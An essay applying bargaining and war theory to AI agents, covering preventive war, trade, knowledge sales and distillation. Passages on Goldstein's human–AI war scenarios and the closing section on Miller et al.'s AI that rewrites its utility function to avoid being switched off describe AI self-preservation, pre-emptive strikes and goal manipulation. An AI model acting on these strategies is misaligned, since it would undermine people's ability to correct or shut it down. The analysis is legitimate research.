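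A shift in power can cause a war even if the two sides don't trade and have no secrets from each other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how. Suppose two agents divide 100 every year, indefinitely, and both care about later years almost as much as the present one. A war would destroy a fifth of this and give the winner the rest, 80 a year. This year the declining agent would win six times out of ten, so war is worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year to it. From next year it would win only once in ten. Its rival could then expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 a year from a war and would accept no less, leaving the declining agent at most 28, so the declining agent does better to attack now.

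The rising agent would like to promise its declining rival 50 a year forever in return for peace. But once it is stronger, it could get more by fighting than by keeping that promise, so the rival can't rely on it. The rising agent can hand over the entire 100 this year, but that doesn't make up for the rival's loss of 20 in every later year. The rival therefore attacks now, in what political scientists call a preventive war.

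Let *d* be the fraction that war destroys and Δ the rise in the rising side's chance of winning. If both sides are patient enough, Powell's condition for war is

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

When war destroys a fifth, power has to shift by more than 25 percentage points. Now add trade that brings each side a yearly gain of *t*, measured as a fraction of the prize, and suppose that war would end it for good. The condition becomes

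Δ(1 − *d*) > *d* + 2*t*

If trade brings each side 5 a year, peace can survive a shift in power of up to 37.5 points. The gain counts twice because the declining side has more to lose by fighting and the rising side will settle for less. Patient agents care mainly about the trade they expect after power has shifted, and present trade hardly matters to them.

Powell shows that an advantage from striking first works in much the same way, since an agent that waits hands the advantage to its rival. Suppose two equal agents are dividing something worth 100, fighting would destroy a fifth of it, and each would win 65 per cent of the time if it attacked first. Each then expects 52 from attacking, so no division can satisfy both. Trade worth 5 to each would lower the share each needs to 47, which would make a deal possible. AI agents that could disable each other through a surprise break-in might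 be in this position even if neither was growing faster than the other.

### How the expectation of a cut-off can start a war

A smaller example shows how much can depend on expectations. A prize of 100 is at stake in each of two periods. The declining agent would win a war with probability 0.6 now but only 0.1 later. War costs it 10, settles both periods and ends all trade. Attacking now is therefore worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to the declining agent.

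If the agent keeps the peace, it can get at most 100 in the first period. In the second, a war would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to it, so a rival that bargained as hard as possible would leave it with nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 in total, and the agent attacks.

Suppose that trade is worth 7 to the agent in each period. If it expects the trade to last, peace is worth 114 and it waits. If it expects its rival to stop trading in the second period, peace is worth only 107 and it attacks, even though trade in the first period is the same. If it is unsure, it attacks when it thinks the chance of a cut-off is greater than four in seven.

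The trade also has to continue on decent terms. Once the rival was stronger, it could demand most of the 7 in return for trading, as the holder of a chokepoint might. A declining agent that foresaw this would treat the later trade as nearly worthless and would attack even though it expected its rival to keep selling.

It isn't always obvious which side is declining. In Powell's account the established power has the motive for a preventive war, yet Japan, the rising power, attacked the United States. *Growth, Import Dependence and War* (Bonfatti and O'Rourke 2014) explains this with a model in which each country needs one unit of raw materials for every unit of industrial capacity. As a country catches up with the leader, it needs more imports, which the leader can blockade in wartime.

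Suppose a follower's industrial capacity grows from 50 to 100, but its own raw materials can still support an output of only 40. The leader's output grows from 100 to 150. In peacetime, the follower rises from half the leader's size to two thirds. But a blockade would cut its output to 40, so if each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined output, the follower's chance falls from 29 to 21 per cent. It may therefore attack early, even though its economy is catching up. An AI agent that was catching up with a rival by renting more and more computing power from it would face the same problem.

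### Trade that strengthens a rival

Trade can also cause the shift in power when states turn their gains into military strength, which Zeng (2024) studies in *Microchips and sneakers*. Trade between the United States and China was 3.6 times as large in 1990 as in 1980, and by 2010 it was more than a hundred times as large. If trade only gave both sides more to lose from fighting, the relationship should have become much safer, but tensions grew. Zeng argues that when the gap in power isn't extreme, trade in strategic goods does less to keep the peace as the weaker side gets better at turning its gains into military strength. He tested this with a measure based on networks of strategic trade and found support for it.

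The two-period example shows why this might happen. Suppose that without the sale of chips, the declining agent would still have a 25 per cent chance of winning a war in the second period. That war would be worth 15 to it, which makes peace worth 115, so it would have no reason to attack. Selling chips to its rival brings in 7 a period but lowers that chance to 10 per cent. Peace is then worth 114 if the trade lasts and 107 if it doesn't. Even if the trade lasts, the seller is slightly worse off than without it, and peace now depends on whether it expects its rival to keep buying.

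Maass asked why any state would trade on such terms, and suggested that it might want to gain on a third state it feared more. A competitor may also be willing to sell the same chips. The rival would then become just as strong whether or not the declining agent sold to it, and by refusing, the agent would only lose the 14 it could have earned. Separate sellers therefore find it hard to hold back, even if they would all be safer if nobody sold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

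What an agent sells also matters. Chips keep working for the buyer after the relationship breaks down, whereas an agent that rents out computing power can withdraw it. But the buyer keeps whatever it made with it, such as a better model. A buyer that depends on renting also has more reason to fear being cut off. Help with AI research may be the most dangerous thing to sell to a rival, because the improvements last and can make later research faster.

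### Agents that improve quickly and unevenly

Large shifts in power are plausible if AI progress is self-reinforcing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, and suggests that this may be the start of a cycle in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. Suppose that two agents start with equal fighting strength, and that one's strength doubles every year while the other's doubles every six months. In the contest formula with a decisiveness of 1, the faster-growing agent's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent in two years. With a decisiveness of 3, it passes 75 per cent in a little over six months. That 25-point shift is Powell's threshold when war destroys a fifth.

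Real fighting strength would probably grow less smoothly than this, since it also depends on chips, electricity and robots. Powell's condition concerns how far power shifts between rounds of bargaining, so agents that renegotiated every hour could adjust their deal as power shifted. Frequent bargaining would help with steady growth but not with a sudden breakthrough.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies bargaining theory to conflict between people and AI systems with roughly human-level power. He gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power: AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and they may speed up their own improvement. People could expect to be weaker later, and they could not trust an AI system to keep a bargain it made while it was weak. They would therefore have a reason to strike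 early, and an AI system that anticipated this might strike first.

Goldstein thinks that some disputes would be especially hard to settle because any settlement would shift power. An AI system becomes stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it accepts an off-switch. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve brings a limited shift in power. But a limited shift may be acceptable. Powell describes a result by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of power. If power changes smoothly with territory, they never fight. The stronger side takes a little at a time, never so much that its rival would rather fight. People might avoid a war with AI systems in this way and still lose most of what they had.

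A war between people and an AI system might also be hard to limit. States at war often spare cities or avoid certain weapons, partly because each expects the other to do the same. They can do this because some limits, such as a border or a ban on poison gas, are obvious to both sides. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is therefore the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more likely than not to show it too. An AI system may have no cities or civilians for people to spare, so neither side could easily guess what the other would regard as a limit.

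This problem might be smaller between AI agents, which could agree to spare one another's stored copies or power plants. It would be greater if they could launch and finish an attack before either had time to offer terms.

When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on a forum, one reader doubted that there would be a single human side and a single AI side. Goldstein replied that his argument needs only one AI system, or several acting together, powerful enough to compete with states. Another reader compared dangerous AI to an earthquake, which nobody can negotiate with. That objection is strong if the AI system is far more powerful than people, but Goldstein's argument excludes such systems.

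Goldstein also proposes giving AI systems property and contract rights so that people and AI systems can trade more and have more to lose by fighting. But as AI systems became able to do without people, people would expect this trade to shrink just as the balance of power shifted against them. Trade would restrain people most reliably if they had good reason to think that AI systems would continue to need them.

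### Preventive war between states

Competition over advanced AI might also lead states to attack each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers the fear that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could dominate the others. A country that believed this might attack its rival's data centres to stop the rival from building it first. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could be another target. Its disputed status already threatens to cause a war between the United States and China.

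The paper also gives reasons to doubt that a country would launch a preventive attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though this reason is getting weaker as AI takes over more of AI research. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, so an attacker might suffer the consequences of a war and gain only a delay. Both leading countries also have nuclear weapons. These are probably the strongest restraint, but the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis to avoid a setback smaller than permanent subjection.

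AI agents that are not states might lack this last restraint. A preventive attack is also more tempting if it captures a rival's machines than if it only destroys them.

### Making it safer to wait

In the two-period example without trade, attacking is worth 110 to the declining agent and waiting is worth 100. Waiting would be worth more than attacking if a limit on the rising agent's growth left the declining agent with a better than 20 per cent chance in a later war, if the rising agent immediately handed over more than 10 from its own assets, or if it guaranteed the declining agent more than a tenth of the second prize. With trade, each of these changes can be smaller. If the declining agent gets 7 from trade in the first period and expects none afterwards, an immediate transfer of a little more than 3 is enough.

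Limits on growth work only if the other side can check them. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises work with Alexandre Debs on shifts in power that come from military investment. If a state's rivals can see the investment perfectly, they would attack to stop it, so the state, knowing this, doesn't invest. Preventive war therefore happens only when rivals are unsure what the state is doing. The argument supports inspecting chips and large training runs, but it fits AI imperfectly. The research that makes an agent dangerous may also be its main source of income, so giving it up would mean losing that income. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that better algorithms may eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could hardly monitor.

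An immediate payment avoids the problem of trust because the declining agent already has the payment when power shifts. But the rising agent may not have enough to offer before it has grown. A share of later gains would be easier to provide, but the rising agent could take that share back unless the declining agent could defend it, for example by holding it as machines under its own control. The agents could also merge, so that neither fell behind the other.

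Defences may be the most promising remedy because they don't rely on any agent keeping its word. If the rising agent's defences lowered the attacker's chance of winning from 60 to below 55 per cent, or raised the cost of attacking from 10 to more than 20, the declining agent would wait even without trade. The declining agent's own defences would also help, because it would have less to fear from being weaker later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports several proposals to develop AI that favours defenders, but cautions that how to do this is still unclear. The order also matters, because an agent that strengthened its ability to attack before its defences would give its rivals a reason to strike while they still could.

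## Trade in knowledge that can be copied

Selling a rival help with AI research is dangerous because the rival keeps the improvements. The same is true of other knowledge. A buyer of an algorithm can go on using it without the seller, whereas a buyer of electricity has to keep buying. Trade in knowledge is therefore a weak restraint on war, and knowledge is probably what AI agents would find easiest to trade.

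Economists call a good nonrival if many people can use it at once without using it up. A recipe is nonrival, since any number of cooks can follow it at once, but a loaf of bread is not. Romer (1989), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, based a theory of economic growth on the idea that technology is nonrival and "partially excludable", meaning that its owner can keep some people, but not everyone, from using it. Research takes far more resources than copying, so if competition pushed the price of a new method down to the cost of copying it, nobody could earn back the cost of the research. In Romer's model, inventors charge more than the cost of copying, and the economy still does too little research.

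AI agents could exchange nonrival goods more easily than people can, because software, data and trained models are files. A person has to study a chemistry textbook to use what it contains, whereas an agent can immediately run a model trained in chemistry. Two agents can gain from such an exchange as long as they have discovered different things, even if they have the same climate and ore deposits.

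### Why one exchange may be enough

Suppose two agents know 100 methods each, 40 of which they have in common, and each method is worth 1 per period to any agent that knows it. If they tell each other everything, each learns 60 new methods and gains 60 per period, which has a present value of 1,200 at a discount factor of 0.95. Before the exchange, each could lose this gain by starting a war. Afterwards, each keeps the gain even if they fight, because neither can make the other forget the methods.

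The agents could trade one method each per period over 60 periods, so that each would have something left to gain until the end. But the delay would cut the value of the exchange from 1,200 to about 380. More patient agents would lose less, and at a discount factor of 0.99 they would keep about three quarters of the value.

Once the two agents have shared everything, only new discoveries keep them dependent on each other. If each finds 5 new methods a period, all different from the other's, then after a break each loses 5 in the first period, 10 in the second and 15 in the third, for a total of 275 over ten periods. If discovery goes on forever, the present value of the loss is 2,000 at a discount factor of 0.95, which is more than the value of the original exchange. If the agents expect discovery to end after ten more periods, the loss is about 800, and when only the last batch remains to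 be shared, it is 100. After that, neither agent loses anything from a break. The restraint would therefore weaken well before discovery stopped, because it depends on the trade that each agent still expects.

The agents must also keep making different discoveries. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) note in *NDAI Agreements* that new ideas often come from recombining old ones. If a full exchange takes each agent from 100 methods to 160, the number of pairs it can form rises from 4,950 to 12,720, which should speed up research for both. But both agents then have the same pairs to explore. If they run similar software, they may explore them in the same order and make the same discoveries. If four out of every five of their new methods were the same, each would lose only 1 in the first period after a break. They could avoid this by dividing the research between them, which would mean deliberately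 relying on each other.

Agents that discover methods at different speeds would not depend on each other equally. If one found nine methods a period and the other found one, the slower agent would at first lose nine times as much from a break in trade as the faster one.

### Paying for something one has not seen

Sellers can't easily offer a sample of an idea, as they can of steel, because the buyer learns the idea by sampling it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer doesn't know the value of information until he has it, and by then he "has in effect acquired it without cost". This problem, now called Arrow's paradox, can stop a sale that would benefit both sides.

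Arrow suggested that buyers might judge information by the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose half of all methods for sale are worth 10 to a buyer and half are worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most 5. If the owner of a good method would lose an advantage worth 6 by revealing it, the owner won't sell, and only the worthless methods stay on the market.

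The buyer can also become a competitor. If ten agents would each pay 10 for a method, the first buyer can resell it to the other nine for 1 each. Arrow added that using information in production reveals at least part of it. If an inventor shows that a certain metal resists heat, others will start testing related metals without paying for the hint.

Stephenson and colleagues tell the story of John Harrison, an English clockmaker who built a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Once he had shown it to the officials who were supposed to reward him, they had little reason to pay, and he waited forty years for the full sum. In the paper's model, an inventor in this position reveals nothing, because an investor can use whatever is revealed without paying. If an invention is worth 100 with an investor's backing and 40 when the inventor develops it alone, the inventor gets 40 and the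 investor gets nothing.

AI agents might escape this problem because they can forget on purpose. Each side sends a copy of its agent into a secure enclave, a part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. There, the inventor's agent reveals everything. If the two agents agree on a price, the program releases the invention and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes the whole conversation. The inventor's agent no longer has to fear theft, so the two sides split the extra 60 equally, which gives the inventor 70 and the investor 30.

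*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies the general ability to commit to forgetting information, which people lack. Erasing the memory of a buyer's agent does not protect the seller if a hidden copy of the agent has been listening, so the hardware has to guarantee that nothing has left the secure enclave where the agent runs. Researchers have broken into enclaves by observing side effects such as timing. *Conditional Recall* also covers agreements to use information only once, which could make a buyer return to the seller each time it needs the same knowledge.

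A more valuable secret tempts more people to break the enclave. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among several enclave providers, so that no single one can read it. Their formula for the highest value that is still safe is

*kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)/(1 − *p*)ᵏ

Here *k* is the number of providers that would have to conspire, *p* is the chance that any one of them reveals the theft, and *C* is the penalty each would then pay. If *p* is 0.2 and *C* is 10, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to 2.5. The limit rises to about 29 if three would have to conspire, and about 103 if five would. This arrangement would suit ordinary commerce, but not a secret that could let one agent overpower the rest, because a thief that gained such power could ignore the penalty.

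Sometimes the seller does not need to show the knowledge at all. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical procedure for convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. A seller could prove that its program solves every problem in an agreed test without revealing the program. *Raziel* (2018), a design for private contracts on blockchains, offers a related answer to Arrow's paradox by letting the parties compute on secret information without disclosing it. These techniques only work for claims that both sides can state precisely. Even then, the proof reveals that a solution exists, so a rival that learns of it knows that a solution is worth looking for.

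All these techniques make it easier to complete a sale, but they do much less to bring the buyer back, since a buyer that pays for a method normally keeps it.

### Experiments with language models

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, tested whether language models would buy information more sensibly if they could read it first. Their simulated market sold passages from 725 research papers to agents that had to answer questions on a budget. Some agents saw only the titles of the paper and section. Others read the passage first, and the market erased from their memory anything they didn't buy. Agents that read first were more likely to buy only the passage that answered the question, by about 18 percentage points for Llama 2, 17 for GPT-4 and 5 for GPT-3.5. In a separate test, Llama 2 agents that could read first also produced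 better answers for the same spending.

These models are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably judge the passages better. The experiment leaves out the harder part of the problem, which is whether sellers would trust the market to erase what the inspecting copy had read. The market erased it automatically, and the sellers had no decision to make. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the design by letting the inspecting copy consult the market itself, which helps when judging one piece of information requires another.

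In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) studied trust directly by having ten models each act for the owner of an invention and reply to a possible buyer. Another model scored how much each reply revealed, from 0 to 1. Over 2,000 runs, the average score was 0.30 when there was supposedly no enclave, 0.45 when the prompt told the models they were in one, and 0.47 when a security check also confirmed it. When the check failed, the average was 0.09.

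None of these runs used an enclave, so a false statement alone got the models to reveal almost 50% more. The successful check added little on average because the models reacted to it so differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models can detect danger but can't reliably recognise safety. Agents like these would reveal too much to a buyer who lied about security and might reveal too little to one whose security was real. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate in guaranteed secrecy formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that couldn't.

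### Selling answers and losing the model

An owner can also keep its knowledge and sell only the results. Companies do this when they host an AI model and sell its answers without handing over the weights. The customer can try a few answers before paying for more, which largely avoids Arrow's paradox. Hosted access restores dependence, because the customer needs the host for every new answer, which the host can use as leverage.

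But the answers carry some of the knowledge. A developer can train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distil those models without permission.

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), six Chinese companies have distilled American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say that DeepSeek used the results to train R1, the model it released in early 2025, and that such copying greatly shortens development and makes it cheaper. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

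By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days to DeepSeek. Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September.

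Alibaba did not immediately comment on Anthropic's September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes the researcher Tian Feng's reply to an earlier accusation against Alibaba, which Anthropic made in June. Tian said that distillation is a common technique and that the charge reflected anxiety about losing technological dominance. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying transcripts of conversations with Claude. The accusers also have an interest in the dispute, and a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a copier learned, though Anthropic reports that fewer exchanges were enough for significant gains in its own research.

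Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's outputs for three successive versions of its Qwen models, so Alibaba evidently still had something to learn from Claude after first copying it. But this kind of dependence gives a model's host little leverage, because a copier that loses access can look for another way in. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks fairly simple to stop but sees no easy way to stop companies from buying other people's conversations with a model.

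### Why knowledge attracts spies more than armies

Conquest transfers land or a power plant from one owner to another. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so an agent that only wants the knowledge has no need to defeat its owner, who may never notice the spying. The incentive to spy grows with the value of the target. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that adversaries have more reason to steal a model's weights as models become more powerful and more expensive to develop.

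Successful spying can make conquest less attractive. In the running example, the victim's assets were worth 100, a fight would destroy a fifth of them, and attacking was worth 62, compared with 40 for trade. If 40 of the 100 is knowledge that the stronger agent has already copied, only 60 is left to capture. Attacking is then worth 0.9 × 48 − 10 = 33.2, so the agent keeps trading. But the copied knowledge may also replace things the agent used to buy. If that brings the value of trade below 33.2, the agent attacks.

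A thief also has a reason to spare an inventor whose discoveries it can keep stealing, much as Thompson's superintelligence spares people because it can take a share of what they produce. The inventor gets no such benefit from the thief and would prefer to be without it.

Some knowledge is valuable mainly because others don't have it. An agent that knows a flaw in its rivals' defences gains nothing if they learn of it and repair it. A thief that copies this kind of secret may want to destroy the original, or the agent that discovered it. Spare copies in several places would make that difficult.

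Theft can also damage the rest of a trading relationship. The American agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, which would harm honest customers who were wrongly suspected. Martindale reports that China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Two agents that steal from each other might therefore restrict trade in chips or metals, which they can't replace by copying a file.

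### What would make buyers come back

Knowledge that nobody has written down is harder to transfer. Lee doubted that chip factories could be restarted from textbooks because the work depends on such knowledge, and a company that buys a design often needs the seller's engineers too. This protects sellers less when the traders are AI agents, since a copy of an agent's weights carries much of its skill. The weights can't include experience with the buyer's own machines, but the buyer's agents could gain it by trial and error, and the seller's advantage would last only until they did.

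Some knowledge goes out of date. Suppose a security program is worth 10 a period while the seller keeps updating it, but loses 2 of that value for each period without an update, because attackers keep finding new flaws. If relations break down, the buyer loses 2 in the first period, 4 in the second and 10 from the fifth onwards, when the program is worthless. Two agents that supplied each other with such updates would both have a lasting reason to keep the peace, as long as attackers kept finding new flaws.

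Agents lose even more from a break when their research is complementary. In the earlier example, each agent found 5 methods a period that worked on their own, so after a break it lost only its partner's 5. Suppose instead that the methods work only in pairs, one from each agent, and that every pair is worth 2 a period to both. Each agent still gains 10 from a period's discoveries while they cooperate, but after a break its own new methods are useless without its partner's. It loses 10 in the first period, 20 in the second, and so on until it learns to do the other's half of the research.

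Reputation could deter buyers from cheating even when a single sale gives them everything they want. An agent that copied a method without paying might lose the trust of every other seller. Schlegel and Sun note that reputation requires patient players and accurate monitoring. Suppose cheating saves an agent 10, and its future trade with everyone else is worth 40. Cheating is then profitable if the others have less than a one in four chance of finding out. That chance may be small for knowledge, since the owner still has the original and might not notice the copying.

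Reputation also depends on recognising a cheat that returns. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts. Anthropic can now require customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. AI agents can copy themselves and open any number of accounts, so a bad reputation would hurt them only if their identities were hard to replace. A shared identity service could provide such identities, but it would also be a chokepoint.

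## Calming the passions of agents that already calculate

A trader with a reputation to protect has a reason not to cheat. Eighteenth-century admirers of commerce thought that trading would also make the trader honest. Hirschman (1982), in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society*, found the most detailed account of this change in a commercial handbook by Samuel Ricard, which went through many editions from 1704. Ricard wrote that commerce turns a proud and haughty man "supple, bending and serviceable". In his account, the man learns to deliberate and to be honest, and he avoids scandal because it would damage his credit, though Ricard conceded that some merchants might only look decent.

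### From glory to gain

Hirschman had already traced the political side of this hope in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). Writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries had stopped expecting religion or moral teaching to restrain people, so they looked instead to interest, the calculated pursuit of material gain. Skornicki and Debray explain in *Après et avec Hirschman* (2019) that these writers saw greed as a fairly harmless passion that could hold back ambition and the love of power. Montesquieu thought people were fortunate to have an interest in not being wicked even when their passions urged them to be.

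Applied to war, the argument has four premises:

1. Rulers who want glory or revenge sometimes fight even when they lose by it, and others can't predict when.
2. People who want gain behave steadily, so others can predict them and deal with them.
3. Commerce strengthens the desire for gain at the expense of the other passions.
4. War brings less gain than peace.

If all four hold, the growth of commerce makes war rarer.

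The running example shows what the third premise contributes. When a fight would destroy three fifths of the victim's assets, attacking is worth 26 and trading is worth 40. Suppose a ruler also values the glory of winning at 20. Attacking is then worth 0.9 × (40 + 20) − 10 = 44, so he attacks. If years of commerce halve his taste for glory, attacking is worth 35, so he trades instead. An AI agent that never cared about glory starts at 26. Commerce has no taste for glory to calm in it, so only the value of the trade it would lose restrains it.

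The fourth premise can also fail. If the fight would destroy only a fifth of the assets, attacking is worth 62 to an agent with no interest in glory. Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist, overlooked this possibility when he defended the old hope during the First World War. He argued that capitalism by itself could lead only to peace, because its calculating spirit was incompatible with the reckless gamble of war, and he blamed the fighting on aristocratic attitudes that capitalism had been too weak to displace. His argument doesn't show that AI agents, which have no aristocracy, would be peaceful, because an attack that succeeds nine times out of ten with small losses isn't a reckless gamble.

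The French sociologist Émile Durkheim rejected the second premise, writing that interest is "what is least constant in the world". The running example supports him in the version where a failed attacker also loses 100 of its own assets. With its goals unchanged, the agent switches from trading to attacking once its chance of winning passes about 83 per cent. A rival that knew the agent's chances could predict the switch, but it could not rely on the agent to stay peaceful.

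Hirschman thought the idea brilliant but partly wrong, because it hid other effects of markets. *Homo Politicus* (2016) adds that he found the hope of replacing glory with gain too optimistic. He also objected to reducing every human motive to interest. That objection applies less to an agent built to pursue one measurable goal, but real AI agents may have other preferences that nobody intended.

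### Preferences that make conflict attractive

An agent can calculate perfectly and still want to hurt its rivals, because calculation is only a way to work out how to reach its goals. The philosopher Max Horkheimer complained in 1947 that self-interest had reduced reason to this kind of instrument, which can't be used to judge the goals themselves.

Clifton uses the term conflict-prone preferences for goals that make fighting seem less bad. A purely spiteful agent acts as though it wanted its rival to do as badly as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept anything less than the settlement it prefers. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions also leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to war.

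Take again the prize of 100 that A would win with probability 0.6, with a war costing each side 5. Suppose each agent subtracts a fraction *s* of the other's payoff from its own. If A gets a share *x*, peace is worth *x* − *s*(100 − *x*) to it, and war is worth 55 − 35*s*. A therefore needs at least (55 + 65*s*)/(1 + *s*). By the same reasoning, B will let A have at most (65 + 55*s*)/(1 + *s*). The width of the bargaining range is the difference between the two:

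10(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*)

Without spite, the range runs from 55 to 65. If *s* is a half, it narrows to about 58.3 to 61.7. If *s* is 1, each agent cares only about how far ahead it is, and the range disappears, because war hurts both equally and so its damage doesn't matter to either.

Trade worth 10 to each side makes the range three times as wide. When *s* is 0.5, this restores the range to between 55 and 65, so trade can make up for moderate spite. When *s* is 1, the range still has no width, because two agents that care only about their lead see no benefit in a trade that helps both equally.

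An appetite for risk can have a similar effect. Suppose A has 5 in reserve, which it would spend on a war, and values its total wealth by its square, so that 100 is four times as good as 50. A would then refuse any share below about 72.5, while a risk-neutral B would concede only 65, so they fight. If each gained 10 from trade, A would accept 62.5 and B would concede up to 75, so they could make a deal. A lottery for the whole prize could also satisfy A, if both sides could commit to accepting the result.

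Trade does not restrain two completely unforgiving agents. If A will fight unless it gets at least 63, and B will fight rather than let A have more than 57, they fight no matter how much trade they lose. Unforgiving agents always insist on these demands, unlike the agents in the earlier example of clashing commitments, which insisted on them only some of the time.

Clifton argues that training could produce such preferences through a process like the one that may have produced spite in animals. Suppose an agent scores 9 and its opponent 10, and the agent can give up 2 points to take 5 from the opponent. Training that rewards high scores discourages this trade, but training that rewards beating the opponent encourages it, because the agent then wins by 7 to 5.

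This danger probably depends on how many opponents an agent faces. In a contest between two agents, the sacrifice improves the agent's score relative to its opponent's by 3 points. Among a hundred agents, the agent loses 2 points and lowers the average score of the others by only about 0.05, while the other ninety-eight benefit from the attack without losing any points. Training agents in pairs or small groups may therefore be more likely to produce spite than training them in a large population.

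An agent might also learn aggression from people. If it infers what its owner wants from the owner's behaviour, it may mistake an angry decision the owner later regrets for a true preference. Clifton argues from evolutionary theory rather than experiments with trained models, so he identifies a risk without showing how large it is. He suggests removing training environments that reward these preferences, as long as this doesn't make the agents less competitive.

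### How anger can protect an agent

Anger can prevent a war as well as cause one, though the doux commerce argument treats it only as a cause. Suppose a thief can steal 10 from an agent it will never meet again. The agent could retaliate, but it would lose another 5 and the thief would lose 20. A purely calculating agent would therefore do nothing, and the thief, knowing this, steals. If the agent would enjoy revenge enough to accept losing 5, the thief expects to lose 10 overall and leaves it alone, so the agent never has to retaliate. Even an uncertain threat may be enough, since the thief does better not to steal if it thinks retaliation is more likely than not.

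Thomas Schelling had worked out the general principle for bargaining. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls hitting on it as a graduate student, while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory. He saw that a person may be able to constrain an opponent only by first binding himself, so in bargaining "weakness is often strength". Someone who burns the bridges behind him can no longer retreat, and an opponent who sees this has to take his threat seriously.

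Hirshleifer and another economist, Robert Frank, applied this to emotions. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), Frank argued that moral sentiments let people commit to acts that would otherwise be irrational. Hirshleifer made his version of the argument in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*. Anger makes a threat credible, and guilt can do the same for a promise, because others will trust someone who would feel terrible about cheating them.

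If they are right, an agent that commerce had made perfectly calm might be easier to exploit. Hirschman ended *The Passions and the Interests* with nineteenth-century observers who, according to Public Books' *B-Sides*, saw that people who value comfort and calm more than freedom are prone to accept a despot. Trade might keep the peace between a strong AI agent and a weak one in the same way, because the weak one would have too much to lose by resisting.

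Anger, however, deters only those who know about it, and it makes mistakes more harmful. If A wrongly blames B for a break-in and retaliates, the two together lose 25. If B is equally vengeful, it strikes back, and they lose another 25 in each further round, whereas an agent that only calculated would stop after the first mistake. AI agents that attacked one another over networks might often be unsure who had done it, and a third party could start such a feud by disguising its own attack.

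### Changing one's own goals

People can't decide to become vengeful, but an AI agent that could edit its own software might. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) study an AI that rewrites its utility function, the exact specification of what it cares about, to influence how others treat it. They quote Stephen Omohundro's earlier suggestion that an AI might add a term that "encourages revenge even if it is costly" and then show that term to a possible attacker.

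They expect an AI to change its goals only if it would do better by its old goals after the change. That usually means that it cares how other agents treat it, and that they can see its goals at least partly. Changing its goals can help more than changing only its behaviour, because other agents respond to the goals themselves. In the theft example, a calculator can't deter the thief by planning to retaliate, because the thief knows that it would abandon the plan after the theft. An agent that really wants revenge can deter the thief because it would carry out the plan.

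Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a story about an AI that cares only about making paperclips. Its programmers fear it and might switch it off. Promising to look after them wouldn't reassure them, since the AI would have no reason to keep its promise once it was safe. So the AI gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips, which lets it survive and make more paperclips than it otherwise would have. Later it makes its goals easier for people to read and gives itself an enormous aversion to yielding to blackmail.

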